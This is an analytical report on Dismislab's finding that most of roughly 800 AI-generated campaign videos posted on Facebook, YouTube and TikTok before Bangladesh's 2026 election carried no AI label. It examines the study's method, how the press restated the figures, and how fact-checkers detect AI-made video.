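# Dismislab's finding on unlabelled AI videos before Bangladesh's 2026 election

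## The February 2026 election and the kinds of AI video used in it

Between 1 and 15 January 2026, 21 Facebook pages in Bangladesh, together with YouTube and TikTok accounts linked to some of them, posted more than 800 AI-generated videos, most with no notice that AI had made them. Abrar and Islam published the count in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules* for the fact-checking group Dismislab on 31 January, twelve days before the country elected its 13th parliament. Many of the videos showed fictional voters, police officers or children praising one party or attacking another.

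An AI-generated video is one whose pictures, voices or both come wholly or largely from a generative model, which is software that creates images and sound on request. Such videos played little part in Bangladesh's January 2024 election. By the February 2026 election they were a routine form of campaigning, and the contest itself had also changed greatly.

### An election without the Awami League

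The Awami League had governed Bangladesh for 15 years under Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. Its rule had become increasingly repressive, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026). In the summer of 2024, students demonstrated against quotas for public-sector jobs. The police responded with violence, the protest grew into a mass uprising, and Hasina fell from power in August. An interim government of technocrats, civil society figures and student leaders, headed by the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Muhammad Yunus, then governed until the election.

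In May 2025 that government banned all activities of the Awami League under anti-terrorism law, pending trials before the International Crimes Tribunal, a national court. The Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs Bangladesh's elections, then suspended the party's registration. The EU observers thought public order could justify a temporary suspension, but noted that the election law provides for cancelling a party's registration and does not mention suspending it. In November the tribunal sentenced Hasina to death in absentia for crimes against humanity. The party's supporters remained active online, calling for a boycott. By election day TikTok posts with hashtags related to the Awami League had drawn about 183 million views.

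Two blocs were left to compete for power. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) had boycotted the elections of 2014 and 2024. Its leader, Tarique Rahman, had recently returned from 17 years in exile, and his mother, the former prime minister Khaleda Zia, died on 30 December 2025. AI videos used the faces of Rahman's wife, Zubaida, and his daughter, Zaima.

The rival bloc was an alliance of 11 parties around Bangladesh Jamaat-e-Islami (Jamaat), an Islamist party led by Shafiqur Rahman. Jamaat's registration had been suspended from 2013 to 2025. Its best-known partner was the National Citizen Party (NCP), founded by leaders of the 2024 uprising. Chatham House's *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026) describes the partnership as a strategic compromise between dissimilar parties, and some founding members of the NCP resigned over it. BNP and Jamaat had been allies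 for years before they became each other's main opponent.

Each party has an electoral symbol, and characters in the videos often name the symbol instead of the party. BNP's is the sheaf of paddy and Jamaat's is the scales. The scales suited Jamaat's campaign, which the EU observers found was built entirely around the message of justice. In a video of 5 January, an AI-generated woman in a rural setting says she loves the scales because they stand for fair judgment. The Awami League's boat and the NCP's water lily appear in AI videos from mid-2025.

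A survey before the vote suggested a tight race between BNP and Jamaat, but BNP won comfortably. In the survey, Jamaat drew younger and more educated voters, while BNP's support came mainly from working-age voters, farmers and labourers. People aged 18 to 37 made up 44 per cent of the electorate, so both sides had good reason to campaign hard on social media.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | The Election Commission announces the schedule |
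| 1–15 January 2026 | Period covered by Dismislab's count |
| 22 January | The official campaign begins |
| 31 January | Dismislab publishes its report |
| 10 February | A 48-hour silence period begins |
| 12 February | Bangladeshis vote for a parliament and in a referendum on constitutional reform |

The period Dismislab studied ended a week before the official campaign began. The law prohibited early campaigning, but all the major contestants had already started, with meetings, posters and online mobilisation. The 800 videos come from this unofficial phase, so they do not show what circulated in the last three weeks before the vote, when, according to the EU observers, the tone between the parties hardened.

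### Dismislab and the platforms it monitored

Dismislab began work in Dhaka in December 2022. It checks viral claims and publishes research on online misinformation. On its *Transparency* page, Dismislab describes itself as a core initiative of Digitally Right Limited, a private company that does research and training in media and technology. The company's two founding directors, chairman Badruddoza Babu and managing director Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, both have a background in journalism. The company funds Dismislab from its research and business revenues, and an outside firm audits its accounts every year.

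Dismislab says that its owner handles only finances and operations and has no say in editorial decisions, but the page does not list the clients whose payments ultimately fund the work. There are nonetheless some outward signs of even-handedness. The examples in the January report include videos for and against both BNP and Jamaat. The EU observers cited the report in their account of Bangladeshi fact-checking, and Prothom Alo's *Unlabelled AI videos fuel confusion ahead of polls* carried its main figures in the national press the day after publication.

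The EU observers considered the three platforms in the count the most important social media for news in Bangladesh. Senior politicians' largest rallies each drew more than 40 million viewers on Facebook, but much of the partisan traffic went through pages with no declared tie to a party. During the uprising, activists had built networks of anonymous profiles, influencers and imitation news pages to get around censorship. Many of these networks survived, some with millions of followers, and by the election their operators were using them largely for partisan ends. Official party pages mostly promoted their own side, while unofficial ones often attacked opponents. An AI video from an obscure supporters' page could therefore reach a large audience through these existing networks.

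The size of the audience is harder to establish. By the end of 2025, almost half of Bangladeshis had internet access, with rates above 70 per cent in urban centres and 36.5 per cent in rural areas. According to Global Voices Advox's *The social media battlefield* (2026), 82.8 million people used the internet and 64 million used social media. The EU observers give higher figures in an annex, with almost 70 per cent of voters online and almost half of all voters active on social media. Dividing all users, including those too young to vote, by the 127.7 million registered voters gives roughly the same percentages. If the observers calculated them that way, they overstate voters' access, and the share of the population online is the safer figure to use. Television also remained the main source of news for large parts of society.

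Abrar and Islam write that many Bangladeshi users mistake AI videos for authentic ones because digital literacy is low. The statistic usually cited for this comes from the BRAC Institute of Governance and Development, a research institute in Dhaka, which found that 82 per cent of the rural population had low or no digital skills. The EU observers repeat it. But the study dates from December 2020, more than five years before the vote, and it covers rural areas, where people are least likely to be online. It gives reason for concern, but it does not measure how well the people who saw these videos in January 2026 could judge them.

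### Synthetic personas, deepfakes and softfakes

The typical video of this campaign became possible only in May 2025, when Google released Veo 3, a model that turns a text description into a short clip with speech. By mid-June, Jamaat supporters were posting street interviews with people who did not exist, and BNP supporters responded within days. *GenAI Storms Bangladesh's Pre-Election Campaigns* (Toma, 2025), an earlier Dismislab study, gathered 70 such clips from Facebook in eleven days. In the 2024 election, Bangladesh had seen only a handful of incidents of AI disinformation, often fake footage of candidates withdrawing or giving speeches.

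A *synthetic persona* is an invented person whom a video presents as a real voter, official or reporter. On 4 January, for example, a Facebook page showed an old man in a crowded market, both generated by AI. He said he would vote for the sheaf of paddy because BNP would give people like him welfare cards and he could stop working as a day labourer. Some personas also draw on an institution's authority. A video of a man in Bangladesh Army uniform urging support for a party had more than one million views when Prothom Alo published *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*. On 14 January, the army publicly warned about such videos.

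A *deepfake* shows a real, identifiable person saying or doing something they did not. Raso, also writing for Dismislab, describes a video in which Zubaida Rahman appears to ask for BNP votes and to offer financial assistance on behalf of her daughter. Fact-checkers found that it was made with AI tools. Still images can also misrepresent real people this way, sometimes with graver accusations. In December 2025 a gunman in Dhaka shot Osman Hadi, a well-known activist and parliamentary candidate, who later died. Three days after the shooting, a photograph was circulating that showed a man named Kayem sitting with the alleged killer. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) reports that the fact-checking organisation FactWatch determined that AI had generated the photograph.

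People often use "deepfake" for both kinds of video, but scholars mostly use it for those that imitate a real person. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 826 academic papers, with manual checks where its answers conflicted. Of the 659 papers that had a definition, 95.3 per cent described the transfer of one person's identity onto another, and only 5.9 per cent covered wholly invented people (a paper could count in both groups). The word goes back to face-swapped intimate material that a Reddit user posted in 2017, and it is still associated with a real victim.

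*Softfake* is a term from Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence. In the definition Toma quotes, it covers images, video or audio doctored to make a candidate "seem more appealing", often by the candidate's own campaign team. Prabowo Subianto's 2024 presidential campaign in Indonesia fits this definition well, although The Japan Times (2024) does not use the word to describe it. Prabowo, a once-feared former general, campaigned with a chubby-cheeked AI cartoon of himself that cradled his cat and made finger hearts.

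Toma considers the Bangladeshi personas closely related to this but distinct. They flatter a party rather than a candidate's image, and both the party and the people who made them say the makers were supporters acting without central direction. Chowdhury watched samples and placed them in a middle ground. In Chowdhury's expert opinion, which is not based on an experiment, they are "more dangerous than the deepfakes we imagine, because we're often less on guard".

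Pawelec and Łabuz object to the softer word in a 2026 article in the *International Journal of Politics, Culture and Society*. They argue that favourable AI media, including invented testimonials of support, can deceive as much as hostile media, and that a mild name may make the public and legislators indifferent to them. Their objection is persuasive in the Bangladeshi case. Viewers can tell that the general is a cartoon, but the old man in the market works as an endorsement only if they believe he is real.

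The AI videos in this campaign were more realistic than the deepfakes in some better-known ones. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) examined 70 items from the 2024 US presidential election and classed 78.3 per cent as unrealistic, such as candidates shown as superheroes or film villains. Such pictures may still influence people through humour or loyalty, even if nobody believes they are real. A fake street interview has little or no influence unless viewers believe it.

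A deepfake misstates what a real person did, so that person can deny it and a fact-checker can compare it with the record. A synthetic persona instead misstates who supports a party, and there is nobody to issue a denial. Many real voters may hold the opinion it expresses, and many old men in Bangladesh no doubt did vote for BNP in the hope of a welfare card, but the testimony is still false. In one video in Dismislab's collection, a supposed journalist asks seven AI-generated people how they will vote, and five strongly favour Jamaat while two support BNP.

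An AI label corrects most of what is wrong with a synthetic persona video, because viewers learn that no such voter ever spoke. A label is less effective on a deepfake, because viewers may distrust the footage and still remember the accusation. The two kinds can overlap, as when an invented shopkeeper says that real BNP members eat at his shop and refuse to pay. A label would show that the shopkeeper is invented, but someone would still have to check the accusation.

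## What Dismislab counted and how many of the videos lacked a label

Abrar and Islam collected 15 days of posts from accounts that regularly published AI-generated videos, then checked each video for an AI label. They found 807 such videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. About 567 of them, roughly 70 per cent, had no label in the platform's main app. Facebook's labels did not appear on its website or in Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the app for cheap phones and slow connections. For people who used those versions, 797 of the videos had no label.

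These totals are calculated from the figures for each platform. Dismislab reports only "over 800" videos and gives a percentage for each platform, but not for all three combined.

### How the researchers arrived at 807 videos

Through its daily monitoring of social media, Dismislab identified 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI-generated videos. Its staff collected every video these accounts uploaded between 1 and 15 January 2026, kept only the AI-generated ones, and sorted them into election campaigning, general political promotion and other material.

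Seven of the 21 accounts had posted the same videos on YouTube and two had posted them on TikTok, so the researchers also reviewed the uploads on those channels for the same 15 days. Finally, they checked which of the AI-generated videos had a label.

This produced 576 videos on Facebook, 181 on YouTube and 50 on TikTok, a total of 807, which fits the "over 800" in the text. Abrar and Islam do not state outright that all the YouTube and TikTok videos were AI-generated, but the total comes out right only if they were.

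On average, each Facebook account posted about 27 AI-generated videos in the period, or nearly two a day. The YouTube channels averaged 26 and the TikTok accounts 25. A few pages may have posted far more than the rest, but there are no figures for individual pages. One administrator the researchers interviewed ran three pages, so at most 19 people or teams were behind the 21 pages.

Dismislab describes its method in two short paragraphs. It does not explain how its staff found the pages, or how often a page had to post AI videos to count as a regular source. It also gives no procedure for deciding that AI had made a video, although it points out a cut every eight seconds as a sign of AI in its two opening examples. Another team therefore could not repeat the selection exactly. The label check is much easier to repeat, since anyone can open a video that is still online and look for the notice.

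### How many videos had no label

In the main Facebook app, 60 per cent of the AI-generated videos had no label. The share was 94.48 per cent on YouTube and 100 per cent on TikTok. The table gives the number of videos behind each percentage, and its last column shows what changes when someone opens Facebook on a computer or in Facebook Lite.

| Platform | Accounts | AI-generated videos | No label in the main app | No label with Facebook on the web or Lite |
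|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 21 | 576 | about 346 (60%) | 576 (100%) |
| YouTube | 7 | 181 | 171 (94.48%) | 171 (94.48%) |
| TikTok | 2 | 50 | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) |
| All three | 30 | 807 | about 567 (70%) | 797 (99%) |

Only the Facebook number in the fourth column is approximate. Sixty per cent of 576 is 345.6, and the 60 per cent is presumably rounded. If so, the true number is between 343 and 348 and the share for all three platforms is between 69.9 and 70.5 per cent, so the rounding makes no practical difference.

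The overall share depends mostly on Facebook, which accounts for 71 per cent of the videos. Two in five of the Facebook videos had a label in the main app, compared with ten of the 181 on YouTube and none on TikTok, although Abrar and Islam call the situation on YouTube and TikTok "identical" to Facebook's. Since the YouTube channels reposted videos from Facebook, some clips may have had a label on one platform but not the other. The researchers did not publish a comparison of the copies, so readers cannot tell how often this happened.

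The 797 in the last column also assumes that Facebook's "AI info" notice was missing from all of the roughly 230 labelled videos on the web and in Lite, which would leave only the ten labels on YouTube. Dismislab writes that the notice is visible only in the main app and shows screenshots of one video in three versions of Facebook, but does not say how many of the labelled videos it opened in all three. It also does not say how many Bangladeshis use each version. A typical Facebook user there could have seen a label on anything from none of these videos to 40 per cent of them, depending on the device and the app.

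The results for YouTube and TikTok come from very few accounts. Two accounts posted all 50 of the TikTok videos, none of which had a label. If their owners never disclosed their use of AI, the finding is weak evidence about TikTok users in general. The same caution applies, less strongly, to the seven YouTube channels. The figure of 94.48 per cent is also more precise than 181 videos can support, since one more labelled video would have changed it by more than half a percentage point.

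The Facebook result comes from a broader sample. Dismislab also found that some Facebook pages had both labelled and unlabelled AI-generated videos, so the missing labels cannot all come from pages that never label anything.

It is less clear what counted as a label. On Facebook the researchers looked for the platform's own notice, but they do not say how they treated a video whose owner had written in the caption that AI made it. Viewers who read the caption would have been warned even without a platform label. The researchers also do not say when they checked, and a platform can add a notice after a video has gone up. The figures describe the labels at some point before publication on 31 January, which may differ from what the first viewers saw.

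Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP separately documented hundreds of AI-generated videos before the vote, and few had an AI disclaimer, according to the agency's story in Digital Journal, *‘Flood’ of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election*. "Few" is too vague to test the 70 per cent figure, but AFP's finding makes it unlikely that Dismislab happened to pick pages that labelled unusually few of their videos.

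### What the number 807 stands for

Abrar and Islam note that some videos appeared on more than one platform, so the 807 uploads include fewer than 807 different videos. If every YouTube and TikTok upload repeated a Facebook video, there would be at most 576 different videos. The number could be lower still if the Facebook pages copied from one another, as similar pages had done before. In mid-2025, Toma found Facebook pages that claimed to be news outlets, including Hikma 24 News and Islamic Time Media, reposting AI-generated campaign clips with their own logos added.

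Uploads are the right thing to count in a study of labels, because each platform decides for itself whether to show one, and a label on the Facebook copy of a video doesn't help someone watching it on TikTok. The count is less suitable for measuring how much material the campaigners produced. Even if every YouTube and TikTok upload was a copy of a Facebook one, about 346 of the 576 Facebook uploads would still have lacked a label in the main app.

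The count also cannot show how common AI-generated videos were in the campaign as a whole. Dismislab chose the 21 pages because they regularly posted such videos, which makes them a purposive sample. This method could have found 807 AI-generated videos whether they made up one per cent of all political videos in Bangladesh or half of them. To estimate the share, researchers would need a random sample of all political videos, or at least of those on a broad list of political pages.

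The share of videos on the 21 pages that were made with AI is also unknown. Dismislab collected every video from these pages, so it must have had the total, but it published only the number made with AI. The AI videos could be nearly everything the pages posted or only a small part of it.

The selection could also have made the unlabelled share look too low or too high. The count would miss any AI-generated video that fooled the researchers. Such a video would probably have had no label, since a label would have given it away, so these misses would make the unlabelled share look too low. But pages that post AI videos every day may be more careless about disclosure than a candidate's official page that uses AI once or twice. If so, the unlabelled share among all AI-generated political videos would be lower than 70 per cent. The study provides no way to tell which effect is larger, and its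 percentages apply only to the accounts it examined.

Some of the 807 videos were not campaign videos. The researchers had a category for general political promotion and another for everything else, and the figure of 576 appears to include both. Their English report does not give the number of videos in each category. In one of its examples, an AI imitation of Zaima Rahman, the BNP leader's daughter, falsely claims that the family has legally adopted her late grandmother's longtime aide. The video does not ask anyone to vote for a party. The description "over 800 AI-generated campaign videos" is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence supports.

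The largest gap is that Abrar and Islam don't give the total number of views, although Dismislab had added up the views of the 70 clips in Toma's study the year before. Without views, a clip that almost nobody watched counts as much as one watched across the country.

The share of *views* that came without a label could be far above or below 70 per cent, depending on whether a handful of the most popular videos had one, because view counts can differ enormously. Earlier in January, Dismislab had investigated a Facebook page called Uttorbongo Television, which had more than 90,000 followers and had posted 35 videos that the group judged to be AI-generated or AI-edited. The most popular, a 28-second clip of a fruit seller criticising BNP, had more than 8 million views when Dismislab wrote about it (Rabbi, 2026, *They look like voters. They're AI*). Five hundred videos with 10,000 views each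 would have had 5 million views in total, far fewer than that one clip.

Dismislab's later figures on AI in the election count separate pieces of misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Raso (2026), in *2026 election misinformation trends*, used the published work of nine fact-checking organisations to count 150 cases of AI-generated political misinformation between 11 December and 20 February. A debunked claim counts once even if a hundred pages repeat it, which partly explains why this total is lower than the 807 videos two researchers found in 15 days. Fact-checkers also had little to refute in many of the January videos, in which invented voters merely stated a preference. The two numbers overlap to an unknown extent, and neither is an estimate of the other.

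### How the press restated the finding

Most of the confusion about the count concerns whether all 800 or so videos lacked a label. Abrar and Islam's headline, which describes unlabelled media flooding the campaign, suggests that they all did. Prothom Alo's news story of 1 February adds to this impression. It reported that most of the videos had nothing identifying them as AI-generated, then said in the next paragraph that Dismislab had found "around 800 such AI-generated videos". A hurried reader would take "such" to mean unlabelled.

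The same story later gave the correct figures for each platform, so readers could work out the true number. It also reported that Facebook's label disappeared on computers and in Facebook Lite. "About 800 unlabelled videos" is nearly right for people who used those versions, for whom the figure is 797, but it overstates the number by more than 200 for users of the main app.

The researchers had written that seven pages posted "the same videos" on YouTube, but the newspaper wrote that the channels carried "similar content". Its readers would have had no reason to suspect that the total included copies.

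Prothom Alo's editorial, *Online campaigning*, contained a more serious error. It put all 800 videos on Facebook, with 60 per cent of them unlabelled, and then listed the 181 on YouTube and the 50 on TikTok as if they were additional. Those figures give a total of 1,031 videos, about 700 of them unlabelled. The error adds 224 videos that did not exist but barely changes the unlabelled share, which comes to 68 per cent instead of 70.

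The editorial also said that the videos contained no disclosure at all, but its next paragraph reported that 60 per cent of those on Facebook had no label. The two statements cannot both be true of the main app, where about 230 of the Facebook videos had a label. The editorial opened with deepfakes and forged news cards used against rival candidates before it turned to Dismislab's analysis. A reader could easily conclude that the 800 videos were similar attacks, when many of them showed invented people praising a party.

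Rabbi's article in The Daily Star accurately described the investigation of Uttorbongo Television, but it is easy to confuse with the larger study because both pieces of research came from Dismislab in the same month and dealt with invented voters. Neither Rabbi nor the later report states whether Uttorbongo Television was among the 21 pages. At least two of the channel's videos date from 8 and 10 January, within the period of the larger count, so adding its 35 videos to the 807 could count some of them twice.

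## How a video is judged to be AI-made

Every figure in Dismislab's count depends on correctly judging which videos were AI-generated. Abrar and Islam name no detection tool and give no error rate, and the only sign of AI they describe is the eight-second cut. Dismislab explains its methods more fully in its fact-checks of single videos from the same election, which draw on visible flaws, searches for original footage, statements from the people shown, detection software and watermarks.

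### Visible signs

Eight-second cuts appear because Google's Veo 3 produces clips of up to eight seconds. Anyone who wants a 30-second street interview has to join several clips, and the joins fall at 8, 16 and 24 seconds. Someone filming a real voter has no reason to cut so regularly, so several cuts at these exact intervals are good evidence of AI, although an editor could cut real footage the same way. The absence of such cuts is only weak evidence that a video is real, because an AI-made video may be a single clip, or its maker may have trimmed the clips to uneven lengths or used a model that produces longer ones.

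Other signs are mistakes by the model. An object may vanish when a hand passes in front of it, or a voice may stay flat while the face shows anger. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests looking for garbled text, faulty hands or teeth, and inconsistent shadows. A physical impossibility is stronger evidence than a flat voice, which is weak evidence because real people often sound flat when reading a prepared statement. A video with no visible flaws could come from a camera or from a good model.

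People are poor at identifying AI videos from the picture alone. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) asked 212 students and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips, 12 of them AI-made or AI-altered. The viewers were right 54.7 per cent of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. They mistook about one in three real clips for AI, and the specialists did no better than the students. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by cropping some clips and changing the speed of others to remove giveaways.

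In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers recognised 68.6 per cent of clips from open-source models as AI-made, but only 52.9 per cent of clips from closed commercial models, a category that includes Veo.

Unlike these viewers, Dismislab's staff could listen to the Bangla speech, knew what Bangladeshi streets and uniforms look like, and saw many videos from the same page. So their error rate was probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

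### Original footage and the people shown

Many false videos in this election were real recordings with false captions, which a fact-checker can expose by finding the original. Dismislab's *Election 2026 DisInfo live* (2026), a running log of fact-checks from polling day and the days just before it, includes a video that supposedly showed people snatching ballot boxes in Rajshahi. Dismislab matched it to a nearly 11-minute live broadcast of an army drill on 8 February. A match like this disproves the caption and makes it very unlikely that AI generated the footage.

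Failing to find an original is weak evidence that a video is AI-made, because a real interview filmed that morning and posted once has no original to find either, just like a synthetic persona video.

Asking the person shown in a video works best when that person has the final say on the matter. One AI-generated video appeared to show Samiran Dewan, an independent candidate in Khagrachhari, withdrawing from the election. He confirmed on social media that he was still standing. This proved the claim false but did not show whether the video was made with AI, since a misleading edit of a real speech could have started the same rumour.

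A denial is weaker evidence that a video is AI-made when the speaker has something to hide. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US president, who in 2025 dismissed White House footage as AI-made although aides had already described it as genuine. A person's silence doesn't prove that a video is authentic, either. Relying on denials doesn't work when the voter in a video is invented, because there is no real person to deny it.

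### Detector scores and the Jashore-2 video

A statistical detector is a model that scores how likely a file is to be AI-made. Developers usually train it on real and AI-made examples. They then set a threshold above which the detector flags a file. A lower threshold catches more AI-made videos but also flags more real ones. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often real videos also score that high.

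Dismislab used DeepFake-o-Meter, a public service operated by the University at Buffalo that runs several detection algorithms. The user uploads a file and chooses which algorithms to run. Each returns its own percentage (University at Buffalo, 2024), so they can disagree about the same video. The service carries a warning that its methods are research prototypes and may give inaccurate or inconsistent results.

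On election day, a video appeared on Facebook with the claim that all voting in the Jashore-2 constituency had ended before morning. It showed several people stamping papers, with coloured ballot boxes in view. Dismislab noted that the stamping was disorganised and that Bangladesh's ballot boxes are transparent. It added that DeepFake-o-Meter had identified the video as almost entirely AI-generated.

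The colour of the boxes is enough to refute the claim about Jashore-2, but it is weaker evidence that AI made the video, because a staged scene or real footage from a country with coloured boxes would look the same in this respect. The case for AI rests mainly on the detector, and Dismislab did not publish which algorithms it chose or what they scored. "Almost entirely" is also ambiguous, because the tool's percentages express how likely it is that AI was used, not how much of the video AI made. This hardly matters for a fact-check, since the claim is false either way, but it would matter in a count of AI-generated videos, which should exclude staged scenes.

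Hive, a commercial detector, is popular with journalists. In a May 2026 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, Hive correctly identified all 15 real images, while another tool, ScamAI, labelled six of them AI-generated. The test did not include video, and 15 images are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A tool that wrongly flags 18 per cent of real images would still identify all 15 correctly about one time in twenty.

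The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that many detection tools did well on some AI content, but none was accurate enough to be trusted completely. It recommended supporting any result with other research, as Dismislab did with the ballot boxes. A low score is even less conclusive than a high one, because detectors miss many fakes in difficult material.

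### Tests on political video, compressed video and Bangla speech

CivicBench, published in November 2026, tests detectors on political video. Cakiroglu and colleagues wrote 1,350 prompts for scenes such as speeches, rallies and interviews, with invented politicians, parties and countries. Eight openly available models each made a clip from every prompt, for a total of 10,800. For comparison, the researchers collected 2,632 real clips, mostly from American government bodies, the Kremlin and demonstrations. They then tested six published detectors that had no training on political video.

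The main measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI clip a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The six detectors scored between 0.448 and 0.781, though the best of them had scored 0.956 on general video. With its threshold set to flag 5 per cent of the real clips, that detector caught only 36.4 per cent of the AI clips.

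Published detectors also wrongly flagged 10.6 to 15.1 per cent of real political clips as AI-made, against a target of 5 per cent. These rates are for the threshold set in training, which a detector keeps in actual use. The researchers' own detector, Tau-Anchor, did much better, with an AUC of 0.941 and false alarms on 6.4 per cent of real clips. It caught 77.9 per cent of the AI clips at the 5 per cent setting.

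The researchers also altered clips to fool the detectors. Changing each pixel by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255 hid nearly every AI clip from detectors not built to resist such attacks. Similar changes made four of the six published detectors flag nearly every real clip tested as AI-made. Dismislab describes no tampering of this kind in Bangladesh.

Cakiroglu and colleagues note that staged conversations involving ordinary voters are a recurring form of political deepfake, but that their benchmark's nine kinds of scene do not include them. Such voters were the typical subject in Bangladesh. The benchmark also leaves out commercial models such as Veo because they mark their output. Its error rates therefore do not apply directly to Dismislab's videos, but they are good reason to distrust accuracy figures measured on general video.

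Social media also makes detection harder, because each time someone downloads and reposts a video, the platform compresses it again and erases some of the faint traces that detectors rely on. Liu, Luan and colleagues simulated this with up to 20 rounds of compression, based on TikTok, WhatsApp and four other platforms, but not Facebook or YouTube. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, none of the 18 detectors caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes. WaveRep's AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates real videos from fake ones, fell from 0.93 to near the level of guessing within five rounds. Ordinary phone camera effects, such as a lens searching for focus, also raised the false alarm rate, by 39 percentage points for a detector called D3.

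Liang and colleagues found a similar drop when they simulated sharing. The average share of fakes caught fell from 46 to 1.4 per cent across five set-ups of models trained to detect them. It is therefore best for fact-checkers to test the earliest copy available.

Detectors of synthetic speech have had little testing on Bangla. *Zero-Shot to Zero-Lies* (Samu, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing audio models on real and synthetic Bangla speech, and the best was right 53.8 per cent of the time. After training on Bangla examples, the most accurate model was right 79.17 per cent of the time and detected almost all the synthetic speech, but about a third of the clips it flagged were real. All the synthetic speech came from one speech generator, so the result may not hold for the voices in Veo clips.

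*When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 speech detectors on 66 languages. These included Assamese, a close relative of Bangla, but not Bangla itself. One detector caught all the synthetic Assamese speech and another caught none, so a result from a detector tested only on English is weak evidence of whether a Bangla voice is synthetic.

### Watermark checks

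SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google's models embed in the pictures and sound they generate. Users can upload a video to Google's Gemini app and ask whether Google AI made it. The app can report on sound and picture separately. In an example from Google, it finds the mark in ten seconds of the audio but not in the visuals.

Late on 11 February, Dismislab reported that a SynthID check had detected a watermark in a video in which Ataur Rahman Khan Angur, an independent candidate in Narayanganj-2, appeared to withdraw from the election. The watermark was evidence that AI had generated or edited the video. Dismislab also found several videos in which Angur called the withdrawal a rumour, which established that he was still a candidate. Dismislab did not report where in the file the watermark was. A watermark only in the sound would have suggested a false voice over real pictures.

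A positive result is the strongest technical evidence in this section, because ordinary camera footage does not contain the mark. However, any use of Google's AI can add the mark, so a real recording with one edited passage can also test positive. A negative result is much weaker evidence. Another company's model might have made or edited the file, and Google says on its help page that the mark may be undetectable after many alterations. Google therefore goes too far when it says on the same page that a negative result means Google AI did not make or edit the file.

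Fact-checkers also need to separate the watermark result from the rest of Gemini's answer, because Gemini combines the scan with its own reasoning. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested three chatbots on videos from OpenAI's Sora. When the videos had no watermark, the chatbots failed to recognise them as AI-made in 78 to 95 per cent of prompts. Gemini had the lowest failure rate, 78 per cent, according to The Decoder.

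SynthID would work well on Dismislab's collection if many of the videos came from Veo, as the eight-second cuts suggest. Abrar and Islam do not say whether they used it. Google currently allows about ten video checks a day, so one person with one account would need about 81 days to check all 807. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, a separate detector is now open to everyone and also covers content from partners such as OpenAI.

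### How errors would change the count

Dismislab's error rates are unknown, so this calculation can only illustrate how errors would affect its count. Suppose the researchers recognised 90 per cent of the AI-generated videos and mistook 5 per cent of the real ones for AI. If the accounts posted *N* videos and *A* of them were AI-generated, the count would be 0.9*A* + 0.05(*N* − *A*) = 807. Dismislab did not publish *N*, so the table uses three invented values. Its last column assumes that the missed videos and the real ones had no AI label.

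| All videos posted (hypothetical) | Actually AI-generated | AI videos missed | Real videos counted by mistake | AI videos without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 891 | 89 | 5 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 832 | 83 | 58 | 71% |
| 4,000 | 714 | 71 | 164 | 66% |

With the same error rates, the count of 807 could be too low by 84 or too high by 93. The share without a label would change much less and stay fairly close to the 70 per cent in Dismislab's data.

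False positives are rare in the top row because Dismislab chose pages that regularly post AI videos, and these pages posted few real videos that anyone could mistake for AI. A page's other posts also provide evidence about each new one, such as a recurring character or format. The administrator of three of the pages told the researchers that they made AI videos, and about 240 of the 807 videos had an AI label, which supports the researchers' judgement. A single clip from an unknown account, like the one about Jashore-2, lacks this evidence.

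This protection depends on whether Dismislab chose the right pages. Its staff chose pages whose earlier videos they had judged to be AI-made, so a mistake about one page could have added dozens of real videos to the count. A second reviewer could have checked for such mistakes by judging a random sample of the videos without knowing which page each came from.

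## What the videos said and who made them

Street interviews with invented voters had circulated in Bangladesh for half a year before Dismislab made its January count. In one from June 2025, an interviewer stops a woman carrying bags home from the market and asks who she will vote for. She says Jamaat, which is unexpected because the vermilion in the parting of her hair suggests she is Hindu. In another, a tired rickshaw puller says he will vote for the scales because he wants justice.

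### The first wave in June 2025

Both clips come from Toma's study of 70 Facebook videos, which had more than 23 million views and a million reactions. None of the 70 had an AI label. Toma concluded that the makers had mostly used Google's Veo. The people behind one of the main sources, a page called Jamaat Shibir Supporters (Shibir is Jamaat's student wing), confirmed that they used Veo 3. Most of the videos were single eight-second clips, but some makers joined several into longer episodes.

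Toma recorded every AI-generated campaign clip that appeared on the author's own public Facebook feeds between 18 and 28 June, then removed repeats. This is a quick way to document something new, but a feed is a poor sample of Facebook. The platform selects posts for each user based partly on what that user has already watched and what is popular with others. Someone who studies such clips will therefore see more of them, and will see the popular ones first.

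The average of 328,000 views per video is probably too high for this reason, and a few very popular videos also raise it. The three most-watched clips for which Toma gives figures together had about 6.6 million views. If all three were in the sample, the other 67 videos averaged about 245,000.

Jamaat supporters appeared to start the trend, but that may be only because the feed happened to pick up their clips first. The study doesn't give the number of videos for each party, so it can't show whether Jamaat led or by how much.

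Jamaat's supporters invented the widest range of characters. Their clips featured fruit sellers, day labourers, professionals, a cleric and young first-time voters. One man wore a Mujib coat, a garment associated with the Awami League, and said he had seen enough of other parties. Toma thought the aim was to present Jamaat, long known for conservative Islamic politics, as a party that all of society accepted.

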